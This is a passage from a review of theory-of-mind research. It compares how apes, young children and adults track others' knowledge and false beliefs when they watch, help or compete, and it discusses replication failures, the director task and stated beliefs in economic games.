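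Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012) offered a less mentalistic explanation. They built a computer model in which a stressed bird hides more food, and the simulated birds re-hid food much as real jays do. Thom and Clayton (2013) then tested real jays and concluded that stress could not explain the behaviour. The evidence from Eurasian jays, a related species, is weaker. Amodio and colleagues (2021) found little sign that these birds protect their food according to what another jay can see or wants.

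Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) let ravens learn to look through a peephole into the next room. When the ravens later heard a recording of another raven next door, they guarded their food more if the peephole was open than if it was closed, although there was no bird there to give visible cues.

### Three tests of false belief

In most of these experiments, the animal needed to know only whether another animal had seen something. Tracking a false belief is harder, because the other animal will act confidently on wrong information.

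Kaminski and colleagues tested false belief with a second version of their game. The competitor, who always chose first, saw a piece of banana go into one of three cups. The experimenter then lifted it out and either put it back or moved it to another cup, sometimes behind a screen that blocked the competitor's view. The subject saw everything except the competitor's choice, and could take a guaranteed piece of apple instead of gambling on the banana. The best time to gamble was after the competitor had missed a move, just as Sally misses the move of her marble.

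The eight chimpanzees went for the banana more often when the competitor had missed the last step. They did so equally whether the experimenter had moved the banana or put it back, whereas six-year-olds gambled more when it had moved. When the experimenter had put the banana back, the competitor still knew where it was because he had seen it go into that cup earlier. Yet the chimpanzees treated it as no riskier than a banana he had lost track of. They may have noticed only whether he saw the last step.

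The chimpanzees' failure does not establish that they cannot represent beliefs, because they could have passed using only the last-seen rule, that others look for things where they last saw them. Kaminski and colleagues suggest, among other possibilities, that chimpanzees find it hard to ignore the sight of real food going into a real cup. Still, apes had by then failed several false-belief tests, and Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but not their false beliefs.

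Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, got a different answer by making the apes onlookers again. They adapted a looking test designed for infants and filmed stories meant to hold an ape's attention. In one, a person in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. While the man is away fetching a stick, King Kong leaves the scene. The man comes back and walks towards a point midway between the haystacks, and an eye-tracker records which one the ape looks at first. In half the films, King Kong changed haystacks before the man left, and in the other half afterwards. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would therefore be right only half the time.

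Of 40 apes, 20 looked first at the haystack where the man believed King Kong was, 10 at the other and 10 at neither. In a second film, about a stone under one of two boxes, the numbers were 17, 5 and 8. The result for the first film fell just short of statistical significance. A repeat with the same apes split 19 to 12, which was well short of significance, but the original and repeat results were significant when combined. The method is also easily disrupted. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the man and King Kong, 28 of 41 apes looked at neither hiding place, probably because they kept watching King Kong.

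In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) gave apes a helping test that three of them had earlier used with infants. A man put a toy in one of two boxes and left. An assistant moved it to the other box and locked both. The man came back and tugged at the box where he had put the toy, and the ape could unlock either one. Apes unlocked the box with the toy on 77 per cent of trials when the man had not seen the toy moved, and on 53 per cent when he had.

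The second figure is higher than expected. A man who has seen the switch knows where the toy is, as Sally does when she has watched the move, so he presumably wants to open the box he is tugging at. The apes should therefore have unlocked the toy box well under half the time. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes find it hard to understand why anyone would want to open an empty box.

A new condition tested whether the apes were using a rule that someone who does not know where his toy is must be looking for it. The man left while the assistant was still holding the toy, so he had no particular belief about which box it was in. When he came back and tugged at a box, apes chose the box with the toy half the time, compared with 72 per cent when he had a false belief.

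| | Kaminski and colleagues | Krupenye and colleagues | Buttelmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | 8 chimpanzees | 41 apes of three species | 34 apes of three species |
| Role | Competitor | Onlooker | Helper |
| Response | Choosing a cup | First look | Unlocking a box |
| Food for the ape | Depended on its choice | Juice wherever it looked | A grape whichever box it unlocked |
| Result | No difference between a moved and an unmoved banana | 37 of 52 first looks went to the believed location | Toy box on 77% of trials with a false belief, 53% with a true one |

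Apes passed these tests as onlookers and helpers but failed as competitors, so competition does not always improve their performance. Buttelmann and colleagues think that having their own food at stake may explain the difference. An ape competing for a banana has to think about a rival's belief while resisting the banana, whereas in the other two studies it got its juice or grape whatever it did. In the films, the object was also gone by the time the man came back, so its real location could not draw the ape's gaze. Competition seems to help when apes must track what a rival has seen, but it may hurt when the task also demands memory and self-control.

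### Seeing through a barrier

Apes could have succeeded in both experiments by using the last-seen rule. In the haystack film, an ape using it would look at the place where the man last saw King Kong. In the helping task, an ape that had learned that people tug at the place where they last saw what they want would unlock the box containing the toy when the man had missed the switch. The rule would give the ape no guidance when the man had last seen the toy in the assistant's hands, so the control for ignorance does not rule out this explanation.

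The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed the goggles test to get round rules of this kind. An animal first learns from its own experience whether it can see through an unfamiliar object. It must then work out whether somebody else can see through the same object, without any help from that person's behaviour. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, added this test to the film about the stone. One group of apes had encountered a white cloth barrier that they could see through from close up, and another group had encountered an opaque one that looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man hides behind such a barrier while King Kong moves the object and finally takes it away. Only apes that believed the barrier was opaque should expect the man to search where the object used to be.

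The experimenters scored each ape by the time it looked at that box (*t*) and at the other box (*o*):

score = (*t* − *o*) / (*t* + *o*)

A score of 1 means that the ape looked only at the old location, and 0 means no preference. Of the 47 apes, 30 looked at the boxes enough to have a score. The opaque group scored significantly above zero and significantly higher than the see-through group, which showed no preference. But the groups did not differ in where the apes looked first, which had been the main measure in 2016. The finding is therefore based on one of two measures, in 30 apes, and needs to be replicated.

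If the result holds up, it is good evidence that apes understand seeing. Both groups watched identical behaviour, so the man's actions cannot explain why their looking differed. The result is weaker evidence about belief. An ape that understood what others see, but did not represent what they believe, could still work out from its own experience that the man could not see the object leave, and then apply the last-seen rule.

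Heyes also suggested that the films might influence the apes' attention or memory without the apes thinking about minds, and that experimenters could test this by replacing the characters with inanimate objects. When the experimenters did this, the apes watched the main events but showed no significant preference for the correct location. But they made far fewer anticipatory looks, so a preference would have been harder to detect. The result counts against Heyes's explanation but does not rule it out.

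### What taking part adds

Other goggles tests allow a comparison between begging and competing. Chimpanzees did not beg more from a person whose visor they knew to be see-through than from one whose visor was opaque. But when competing for food, they preferred to steal from behind a screen they knew to be opaque rather than an identical-looking one they had seen through. Both tests required the same inference about what another could see, which the chimpanzees used only when stealing.

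An interactive test can give an animal a reason to use what it knows and show that it does so without prompting. Unlike Sarah, a subordinate that stays in its cage or a jay that moves its food is solving its own problem. But an animal may fail simply because it doesn't care about the task or misunderstands its partner's intentions, as a chimpanzee might when a human offers to share food.

More recent work suggests that some apes can also do this when they cooperate with people. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three male bonobos. Each bonobo watched someone hide a treat under one of several cups while its human partner either could or could not see. The partner then looked for the treat and gave the bonobo what he found. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen where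 the treat was hidden. They adapted what they communicated to what their partner had seen, but three animals with long experience of people are weak evidence about bonobos in general.

The bonobos might have been responding to the partner's ignorance, or just to something having blocked his view. Neither explanation requires them to attribute a false belief to him. In a harder version, the partner would watch the hiding but miss a later switch between cups. A bonobo that tracked his belief should point more urgently when he was about to lift the wrong cup than when he had no idea where to look. The last-seen rule, that people search where they last saw an object, would explain this result equally well unless the experimenters also let some partners learn of the switch without seeing it.

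## Experiments with children

Researchers have to infer where an ape expects somebody to look from its choices and glances. With children, they can compare these with what the child says. Most three-year-olds give the wrong answer to the standard question about a false belief, yet in some experiments children half that age seem to take such a belief into account. Psychologists have argued for about twenty years over whether infants understand something that three-year-olds cannot put into words, or whether the infant experiments measure something simpler than an understanding of belief.

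### What children say

The Sally-Anne task is based on a story by Wimmer and Perner in which a mother moves her son Maxi's chocolate from one cupboard to another while he is out. The child hearing the story has to point to the cupboard where Maxi will look. Each child heard two such stories. None of the children aged three to four pointed to the right place in both, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

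*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies and found that children go from worse than chance to better than chance during the preschool years. The younger children are not guessing, because a guesser would be right about half the time, whereas most three-year-olds point to where the chocolate really is. Some changes made the question easier, such as letting the child help to move the object or presenting the move as a trick on the character. But these changes helped older and younger children about equally, so taking part raised children's scores without removing the shift with age.

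### Looking and catching

Clements and Perner (1994) kept the story and watched where the children looked. In their version, a mouse is about to return through one of two exits, one near where it left its food and the other near where the food is now. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) write in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* that young three-year-olds looked at the exit that matched the mouse's false belief and then named the other one.

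Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) showed films to 20 children aged about 25 months without asking them a question. The children first saw a person fetch an object from one of two boxes. Later the object moved from the first box to the second and then left the scene, so it could not attract the child's gaze. Some children saw a film in which the person missed all of this and should still have believed that the object was in the first box. The others saw a film in which she missed only the object's removal and should have believed that it was in the second. In both cases the children tended to look first, and for longer, at the box that fitted her belief. A child who favoured the first or the last hiding place would have done well with only one of the films.

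The children in these experiments were all onlookers. Garnham and Perner (2001) had children aged two and a half to four put a mat at the bottom of one of two slides so that a character would land safely. As described earlier, the children's mat-moving fitted the character's belief better than their words did, though the evidence was weak.

Barone, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* (2022) with 81 children, 50 of them around their third birthday and 31 around their fourth. A hungry bear puppet comes down one of two slides to get food from the box at the bottom. The child has already seen that the bear falls and hurts herself if nobody catches her, and has to catch her with a sieve. In one version the bear sees the food go into a box and sees another puppet move it to the other box. In the false-belief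 version she sees the food go into the first box but doesn't see it moved. Barone and colleagues added a version in which she sees neither, so she doesn't know where the food is.

| What the bear saw | Children who looked first at the full box | Children who held the sieve by the full box |
|---|---|---|
| The hiding and the move | 77% | 79% |
| Only the hiding (false belief) | 43% | 46% |
| Neither (ignorance) | 51% | 65% |

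The children clearly responded to whether the bear had seen the move. But if they had attributed a false belief to her, most of them should have gone to the empty box in the second row, and their choices there did not differ from chance. Barone and colleagues suggest that the children used a simpler rule, that someone who has seen what happened will succeed and someone who hasn't may or may not. The children's looks fit this rule well, but their catches fit it less well, because they went to the full box more often when the bear was ignorant than when she was mistaken. Barone and colleagues point out that an ignorant bear could come down either slide, so children who had to choose may have defaulted to the box with food in it.

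An average near 50 per cent could also come from two groups, with half the children understanding false beliefs perfectly and half not at all. In that case, the children who went to the empty box should also have been the ones who passed a verbal false-belief question. But only the first look in the false-belief version was correlated with success on the verbal question, and only weakly (0.25, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The children's looks and catches agreed closely, so acting on the bear's behalf did not bring out an understanding that their looks had failed to show.

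The experimenter also made the task easier by saying aloud that the bear had not seen the move and correcting any child who disagreed. The children therefore did not have to work out what the bear had seen, but most of the three-year-olds still did not act on what it would believe as a result.

### Finding a sticker and helping an adult

In Call and Tomasello (1999), the child took part in a game and had to take account of another person's false belief to win a prize. One adult hid a sticker in one of two identical containers without letting the child see which, while a second adult watched. The second adult left, and the first swapped the containers in front of the child. When the second adult came back, she tried to help by putting a marker on the container that now stood where she had seen the sticker hidden. The child had to realise that the second adult was mistaken and choose the other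 container. The 28 children were four and five years old. Their results correlated strongly with those from a verbal version of the same game and were consistent with the ages at which children usually pass verbal tests.

This result is useful because some psychologists attribute young children's errors to the difficulty of ignoring where an object really is. In the sticker game, the child doesn't know where the sticker is until she has allowed for the adult's mistake, yet children did no better when taking part in the game than on the verbal test. But the game requires several steps of reasoning, which may itself be hard, and the youngest children in the study were four, so the study does not show how three-year-olds would do on an easier version.

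Much younger children seemed to pass the helping test that Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello published in 2009. In this test, which Buttelmann later adapted for apes, the child can unlock either of two boxes for an adult whose toy has moved from one to the other. *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures* (Buttelmann, 2017) gives the ages as 16, 18 and 30 months. If the adult had missed the move, most children opened the box with the toy, but if he had watched it, most opened the empty box he was tugging at. However, Poulin-Dubois and colleagues (2020) report in *Testing the stability of theory of mind* that 43 per cent of the sample did not help at all or needed a parent's assistance. In their own version, they seated infants at a table to reduce this share.

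A child could do this just by assuming that someone who does not know where his toy is must be looking for it. The original test did not control for this possibility, though the ape version later did.

In 2014, a team led by Buttelmann tested a different kind of false belief. They taught 18-month-olds that certain boxes contained building blocks, and then put a spoon in one. When an adult reached for that box, the infants could hand her a block or a spoon, and their choice depended on whether she knew about the spoon. Nothing changes place in this task, so a rule about where people look for things does not help the infants. But they might still have learned a different rule, that people who reach for that kind of box want blocks.

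Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) tested whether infants would step in before an adult made a mistake. They reported that 18-month-olds did, and that the infants were responding to the adult's false belief and not merely to the adult's ignorance. This would be stronger evidence than the original helping test provided, since the infants had to predict a particular error and act to prevent it.

### The replication record

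From about 2015, other laboratories tried to repeat these experiments, often with larger samples. In *Infants' performance in the indirect false belief tasks*, Barone and Gomila counted the articles published up to 2020. Their first category is the looking-time method that Onishi and Baillargeon used.

| Measure | Child's position | Articles | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
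| Looking time after the action | Onlooker | 16 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Looking ahead of the action | Onlooker | 13 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Helping or pointing | Participant | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The counts don't account for how large or careful each study was, and they probably make the early findings look stronger than they are. In an earlier meta-analysis of 56 experimental conditions with children under two, Barone, Corradi and Gomila found that more recent articles were less likely to report success. Barone and Gomila think that newer studies have larger samples and better controls, and that journals now publish negative results more readily. Most of the positive evidence also comes from a single laboratory.

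The looking-ahead studies have been the hardest to replicate. Schuwerk and colleagues failed twice to replicate the result of Southgate and her colleagues, first with 48 children aged two to three and then with 78 aged 25 months. Zmyj, Prinz and Daum (2015), in *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, found that only 7 of 22 infants looked first at the side that fitted the actor's false belief. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds with the original films, and their team included two of the original experimenters. Only about half the children looked towards the right place even when they did not need to consider a false belief. If children do not look ahead in this simpler case, their looks in the false-belief case cannot show whether they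 understand beliefs. The failure is therefore evidence against the method.

Most attempts to replicate the original helping experiment have either partly succeeded or failed. According to Barone and Gomila, children in several of them behaved differently depending on what the adult had seen, but did not choose the right box more often than chance in each condition. Other attempts found no difference. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave four non-verbal tests to the same 66 two-year-olds and replicated neither the looking-ahead result nor the interactive one, in which children point to warn an adult. The results of *Actions do not speak louder than words* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020) suggest that children solve interactive and verbal tasks at the same age, around four.

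Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) noticed that a child could pass some of these tests by tracking only whether a person knows something. According to Barone and colleagues, tests that clearly require an understanding of false belief tend overall not to replicate, while the results that do replicate tend to have simpler explanations. This is strong evidence that young children keep track of what others have seen, but weaker evidence that they understand others' false beliefs.

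The largest test so far weakens even the first of these conclusions for looking-ahead studies. It comes from ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between researchers who reported the early successes and researchers who failed to repeat them. Its first results appear in the preprint *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months an animated bear chasing a mouse. The mouse runs through a forked tunnel and hides in a box at one of the two exits, and the bear follows. In the test films the mouse changes boxes, and the bear either watches or is away while the mouse hides. The bear never has a false belief about which box the mouse is in, so a toddler only needs to distinguish knowledge from ignorance.

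A toddler who takes account of what the bear knows should look more at the mouse's exit when the bear has seen where the mouse went. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025), which includes the full manuscript, reports the opposite pattern. Based on the fitted statistical model, toddlers looked at the mouse's exit for about 56 per cent of the time they spent looking at either exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and 66 per cent when it did not. Their first looks showed the same pattern, but the evidence for a difference was weak. Adults looked as the researchers had predicted.

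The toddlers had looked ahead to the correct exit when the mouse hid and the bear followed, so this time the method was not obviously at fault. While the mouse was changing boxes, toddlers glanced between the two animals less often than adults did, so they may have been following the mouse too closely to notice that the bear was watching. The researchers also suggest that toddlers may have expected the mouse to give the ignorant bear a hint so that the game could go on. They devised both explanations after seeing the results, and a false-belief version of the same film would be hard to interpret until someone tests these explanations.

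### Early, gradual or without beliefs

*Psychological Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) argues that infants already understand false beliefs, and that three-year-olds fail the standard question because they also have to follow the language, remember the story and resist pointing to where the object really is. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) adds that young children have little experience of conversations about beliefs and may misread what the adult wants to know. For instance, a child might take "Where will Maxi look?" as a request to help Maxi find his chocolate.

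Some of the positive evidence is hard to dismiss as a quirk of one method. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers preferred characters who meant well, even when those characters failed to help because they had a false belief about where a toy was. But if infants understood false beliefs and only the verbal question hid it, well-designed nonverbal tests should give reliable results, and most have not. Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate replied in 2018 that some replications differed from the original experiments in important ways. These differences may explain some of the failures to replicate the helping results, but not why Kampis and colleagues found no effect with the original films.

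Other psychologists think that children come to understand belief in stages. Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022) describe two such accounts in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*. Apperly and Butterfill propose that people have two systems. The first develops early and automatically records which objects a person has encountered and where. The second develops later, depends on language and self-control, and represents beliefs as such. Perner and Roessler argue that three-year-olds explain actions by facts. The chocolate is in the cupboard, so Maxi has a good reason to look there, and "the cupboard" is a sensible answer to the question of where he should look. At four or five, children come to see that what is reasonable for Maxi depends on what he thinks the facts are.

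Moll and colleagues offer a third account, which bears on the difference between watching and taking part. They argue that children first understand beliefs practically, while dealing with a mistaken person, and only later can step back and judge what that person thinks. In their view, a toddler can prepare for what a mistaken partner is about to do but cannot yet state it as a prediction.

If they are right, children should succeed as participants before they succeed as onlookers or answer questions correctly. There is little evidence for this order. Children in the bear experiment did no better with the sieve than with their eyes, and in the work by Wenzel and colleagues, taking part did not help children succeed earlier. The early findings with infants who only watched are as much a problem for this account as for Gallagher and Hutto's. If those findings don't hold up, the problem disappears,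 but the helping results that support the account have often failed to hold up too.

Barone and Gomila doubt that infants attribute beliefs. They point out that someone who has a belief thinks of its object in a particular way. Suppose Maxi believes that his chocolate is in the green cupboard, which is also his mother's favourite piece of furniture. He may not believe that the chocolate is in her favourite piece of furniture, because he may not know that the cupboard is her favourite. To attribute a belief to Maxi, a child has to grasp how he thinks of the cupboard. An infant can pass the non-verbal tests without grasping how the person thinks of the object, by keeping track of where the person and the object have been and what the person was attending to, and by understanding that the person is trying to do something.

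They call what infants do second-person attribution. The infant sees a person as wanting or attending to a thing, much as she might see that someone likes her, without representing the person's thought as a statement that could be true or false. This explains why infants might respond to what people have seen without showing a firm grasp of error. The name fits the helping tests better than the looking tests, though, because an infant watching a film is not interacting with anybody. The account also needs a sharper test. An experimenter could show a child an object with two identities, such as a pen that is also a rattle, and let an adult see only that it is a pen. A child who tracks people and objects but not beliefs should expect the adult to go to that object when she wants a rattle.

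### Changing what somebody believes

In most of these experiments, the other person already holds a belief, and the child must predict its effects or work around it. But to deceive someone, the child must create the belief. According to Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021), children under four usually cannot deceive others and need extensive training to do so systematically in a game. They therefore tested four-year-olds, who could win stickers by giving another player a false belief. In one version only the child would win, and in the other both players would. The children did better when they were cooperating. Chimpanzees showed the opposite pattern with food, and the children's result suggests that a competitive test could underestimate a child's ability.

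Persuasion requires the child to change someone's belief or desire by choosing what to say. In tasks like those of Bartsch and London (2000), the child hears about somebody who wants a parent to agree to something, such as buying a pet, learns what the parent thinks, and then picks an argument. If the mother objects that birds are noisy, the child should choose "this one is quiet" over "this one is pretty". Bartsch, London and Campbell (2007), in *Children's attention to beliefs in interactive persuasion tasks*, moved from stories to interaction, and in 2011 Bartsch and other colleagues had children argue with both puppets and people.

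In *Use of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument*, Kołodziejczyk gave picture stories to 253 children aged four to eight, who made up or selected arguments to persuade a parent. Older children used more arguments that addressed the parent's belief, and children who did better on false-belief questions, including second-order ones, were more likely to use them. Performance on a spectatorial test therefore somewhat predicted whether children chose a suitable argument.

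How good a guide it is depends on how much of the connection is due to age, since eight-year-olds are better than four-year-olds at almost everything. Researchers can estimate what remains once they allow for age. If *r* is the correlation between false-belief and persuasion scores, and *a* and *b* are the correlations of each score with age, the remaining correlation is

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

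Suppose children's scores for understanding beliefs and for persuading people correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with age at 0.6. Controlling for age reduces the correlation between the two scores to (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22. In this invented example, the apparently substantial link would exist mostly because both abilities improve with age.

A choice between two arguments also makes persuasion easier than in real life. A child who guesses on four such questions has a 31 per cent chance of getting at least three right. She can also match "noisy" with "quiet" because the words go together, without considering what the mother believes. Most importantly, the experimenter has already thought of the good argument for her, and a child who recognises it might never have thought of it herself. When the story is about somebody else's parent, the child is also still an onlooker, and nobody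 replies to her.

In *Nimble negotiators*, Peterson, Slaughter and Wellman (2018) avoided the forced choice by holding unscripted persuasive conversations with 167 children aged 3 to 12, including deaf and autistic children, who often pass theory-of-mind tests later than others. In all groups, older children used more arguments that were rich in information. Such conversations are much closer to what people do when they try to change someone's mind, but a fluent, confident talker can give an informative argument without fitting it to the listener. To distinguish fitting an argument to the listener from talking well, an experimenter would have to give the same child several listeners with different beliefs and see whether the child's arguments change with them.

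## Experiments with adults

Nearly all adults can say where Sally will look for her marble. If an adult acts as though her partner knew something he doesn't, she probably understands other minds but did not use that understanding, whereas a three-year-old who did the same might not yet understand false belief. Psychologists have mostly studied whether adults use what they understand about other minds by having them follow instructions, and economists by having them play games for money.

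### The director task

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, argued that adults do not reliably use their theory of mind to interpret what others do. Each participant played a game with a "director", who was secretly working for the experimenters. The two sat on opposite sides of an upright four-by-four grid of compartments holding everyday objects. Most compartments were open on both sides, but a few had a cover that blocked the director's view. The director told the participant which objects to move and where.

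On the critical turns, the director's words could refer to two objects. For example, she might say "move the tape" when a cassette tape was in an open compartment and a roll of sticky tape was in a covered one. She could not see the roll and did not know it was there, so she had to mean the cassette. In a control condition, the experimenters replaced the roll with something nobody would call tape, such as a battery.

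*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that 71 per cent of Keysar and colleagues' participants tried to move the hidden object at least once in four critical turns, and 46 per cent at least twice. Participants made this mistake on 30 per cent of critical turns, and never in the control condition.

Participants put the hidden object into an opaque bag themselves and took the director's role during practice, so they had every chance to notice what the director did not know. In another version, the director had a false belief about the hidden object. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, report that participants did about equally badly whether the director was mistaken or merely ignorant.

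The director task is interactive because the participant has to act, and the right action depends on what the director can see. In its usual form it does not involve a false belief, so it should be easier than the Sally-Anne question. But the participant has to consider the director's view without being asked to, while seeing an object that fits the director's words but is hidden from the director.

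### Is it a test of attention?

Difficulty ignoring an object that matches what they have just heard does not seem to fully explain adults' errors on the director task. Apperly and colleagues (2010) tested this explanation by giving some participants a rule to ignore certain compartments instead of a director to think about. The right answers were the same in both versions, but people made more errors with the director. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task*, found the same pattern online. Participants chose the hidden object on 15.8 per cent of critical turns with a director and 3.1 per cent with a rule.

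Legg and colleagues also tested a harder kind of perspective-taking by putting red see-through barriers in front of some objects, so that a blue ball looked purple to the director. Participants now had to work out how objects looked to her as well as whether she could see them, yet they made no more errors (10 per cent). The errors therefore seem to come less from working out the director's view than from applying it, or from having less attention to spare while doing so.

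Wang and colleagues studied how adults apply what they know about another person's perspective. They told all participants that the director, who asks for objects, could not see certain objects and could not be asking for them. They also gave half the participants a worked example in which she asks for "the short torch" and must mean the middle-sized torch, because the shortest is hidden from her. The error rate was 55.8 per cent without the example and 5.5 per cent with it. In a second experiment, explaining which torch she must mean reduced errors, but warning participants not to choose the torch that only they could see had no significant effect.

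Most participants who saw no example got one of the first few turns right, so they could do the task. After their first correct answer, they were still wrong about half the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that people often neglect to work out what another person's perspective implies, though they can do it when prompted. The example may also have taught some participants to skip every covered compartment, a shortcut that would let them do very well without thinking about the director any further.

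Rubio-Fernández (2016) showed in *The director task* that this can happen. She had 21 pairs of students play on two computers. The follower saw four objects, one of them on a grey background, and believed that the director could see only the other three. Partway through, without telling either player, the experimenter began to move the grey cell on the director's screen, so that the director could now see the object the follower thought was hidden. If the grid held an orange fish and a blue one, the director would naturally ask for "the orange fish". A follower keeping track of the director's view had reason to wonder why she mentioned the colour, when she should have been able to see only one fish.

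Afterwards, 16 of the 21 followers said they had suspected that the director could see the grey cell, and all 16 could give examples. Four others had noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore that cell. Every follower clicked on the right objects throughout. The four who ignored the cell had stopped monitoring what the director knew, yet the usual scoring would rate them as excellent perspective-takers because the hidden object did not distract them. The questionnaire asked directly about suspicion, which may have encouraged some people to report it, and one cell in four is much easier to ignore than several in sixteen. But the experiment shows that people can score perfectly through selective attention alone, and that someone may look at the hidden object because she is thinking about the director.

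In a version of the director task, Santiesteban and colleagues (2015) replaced the director with a picture of a camera. Adults performed about equally well with either, and the experimenters concluded that people do not need to think about minds to do the task. Rubio-Fernández points out that the "director" in that study was also a picture. Participants could attribute thoughts to it only by pretending, so the fact that they treated it like a camera is weak evidence about how they treat people.

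### Careful speakers and lazy listeners

The director in the original experiment followed a script, and a real speaker might have worded the instructions better. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, repeated the experiment online with 116 pairs who typed messages to each other. Some directors had to send the original wording on critical turns, while others could write what they liked. Listeners tried to move the hidden object on 51 per cent of critical turns with the scripted wording and on 20 per cent with the directors' own wording.

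Directors who chose their own words were more specific than the scripts, even though they could not see the object that might cause confusion. Independent judges thought that the scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, but that the directors' own phrases fitted the intended object much better. In a separate experiment with coloured shapes, speakers added an average of 1.25 words when they knew that some cells were hidden from them, although a shorter description would have distinguished the target from the other shapes they could see. They were allowing for objects that only their partner might see.

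Moving an object the director doesn't know about is always a mistake, because she cannot be asking for it, however badly she phrases her request. Hawkins and Goodman therefore went too far in 2016 when they concluded from a smaller version of this experiment that the listeners' apparent failures were really successes. They argued that a listener who expects a careful speaker is right to pick whatever best fits the speaker's words.

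The 2018 account is more convincing. Hawkins and colleagues propose that taking another's perspective costs effort, and that people decide how much to invest partly by how much they expect their partner to invest. In a simplified form, a listener should check the director's view when

*e* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the chance of a mistake that checking would prevent, *L* is the cost of making it, and *c* is the effort of checking. With a careful director, *e* might be 1 in 50. With a scripted one it is closer to 1 in 2, which makes checking 25 times as valuable. *L* was small in this experiment in any case, because the object went back to its place after a mistake and the pair tried again.

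If listeners adjust in this way, they should make fewer mistakes as they learn how vague their partner is. Across both groups, errors fell from 43 per cent on the first critical turn to 30 per cent on the fourth. But practice could produce the same improvement, and a listener who had fully adapted to a scripted director would rarely make mistakes.

The director task therefore measures different things in different versions. When the speaker is scripted and little is at stake, it shows how often adults bother to consider another person's view unprompted, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they are able to.

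### Stating a belief and acting on it

Economists can compare prediction with action more directly by asking a player what she expects her opponent to do and then checking whether her own move is a best response to that stated belief. A move is a best response if no other move would earn more on average were the belief correct.

Suppose Grace chooses a row in the table below while Harold, without seeing her choice, chooses a column. The first number in each cell is what Grace earns and the second is what Harold earns.

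| | Harold plays Left | Harold plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Grace plays Top | 9, 3 | 2, 6 |
| Grace plays Bottom | 4, 2 | 5, 4 |

Harold earns more from Right whatever Grace does. Grace notices this and says there is an 80 per cent chance that he will play Right. Her expected earnings are then

Top: (0.2 × 9) + (0.8 × 2) = 3.4

Bottom: (0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 5) = 4.8

so her best response is Bottom. But if she forgets about Harold's incentives when she comes to choose, and treats his two moves as equally likely, Top looks better, at 5.5 against 4.5. She would have predicted him well and then played as if she had made no prediction.

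In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's (2008) *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, participants played 14 different games in which each player had three possible moves, and also stated how likely they thought each of the opponent's moves was. In almost half the games, they failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing moves.

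Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games*, found closer agreement. In ten games, also with three moves each, about 67 per cent of choices were best responses to stated beliefs. Random choices would be best responses a third of the time, so players in both studies used their predictions, but far from consistently. The difference between the studies suggests that the size of the gap between prediction and choice depends a good deal on the games.

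In some of these apparent failures, the player may still have used her belief. Grace might care about Harold's earnings as well as her own. With the same 80 per cent forecast, she and Harold can expect to earn a combined 8.8 if she plays Top and 8.4 if she plays Bottom, so she could choose Top out of generosity while still taking his likely move into account. A player who dislikes risk may also turn down the option with the highest average payoff. A simple count also treats all departures alike, even those that barely reduce a player's expected earnings. If Grace had put the chance of Right at 65 per cent, choosing Top would have lowered hers by only 0.2.

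Even so, these results are a useful human baseline. Many adults predict an opponent correctly and then make a poor move, so perfect consistency is the wrong standard for judging anyone else. Consistency also doesn't measure accuracy, since a player can respond perfectly to a belief that is badly wrong. Regret, used in some games with language models, avoids this problem by comparing a player's earnings with those from the best reply to what the partner actually does.

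### Live partners and recorded ones

Neither the director task nor the matrix games isolate the effect of taking part. Brain-imaging researchers have tried to isolate it by comparing interaction with observation, though many of their participants did not actually interact with anyone.

Tylén, Allen and colleagues (2012), in *Interaction vs. observation*, scanned 22 adults while they watched five-second clips of an actor at a table with a cup or a piece of fruit. In some clips, the actor looked up, made eye contact, raised the eyebrows and nodded before setting the object down for somebody or holding it out to show. In others, the same actors made the same gestures with the same objects, but without these signals. After every two clips, participants said whether they had seen the same person or the same object, which kept their attention on both.

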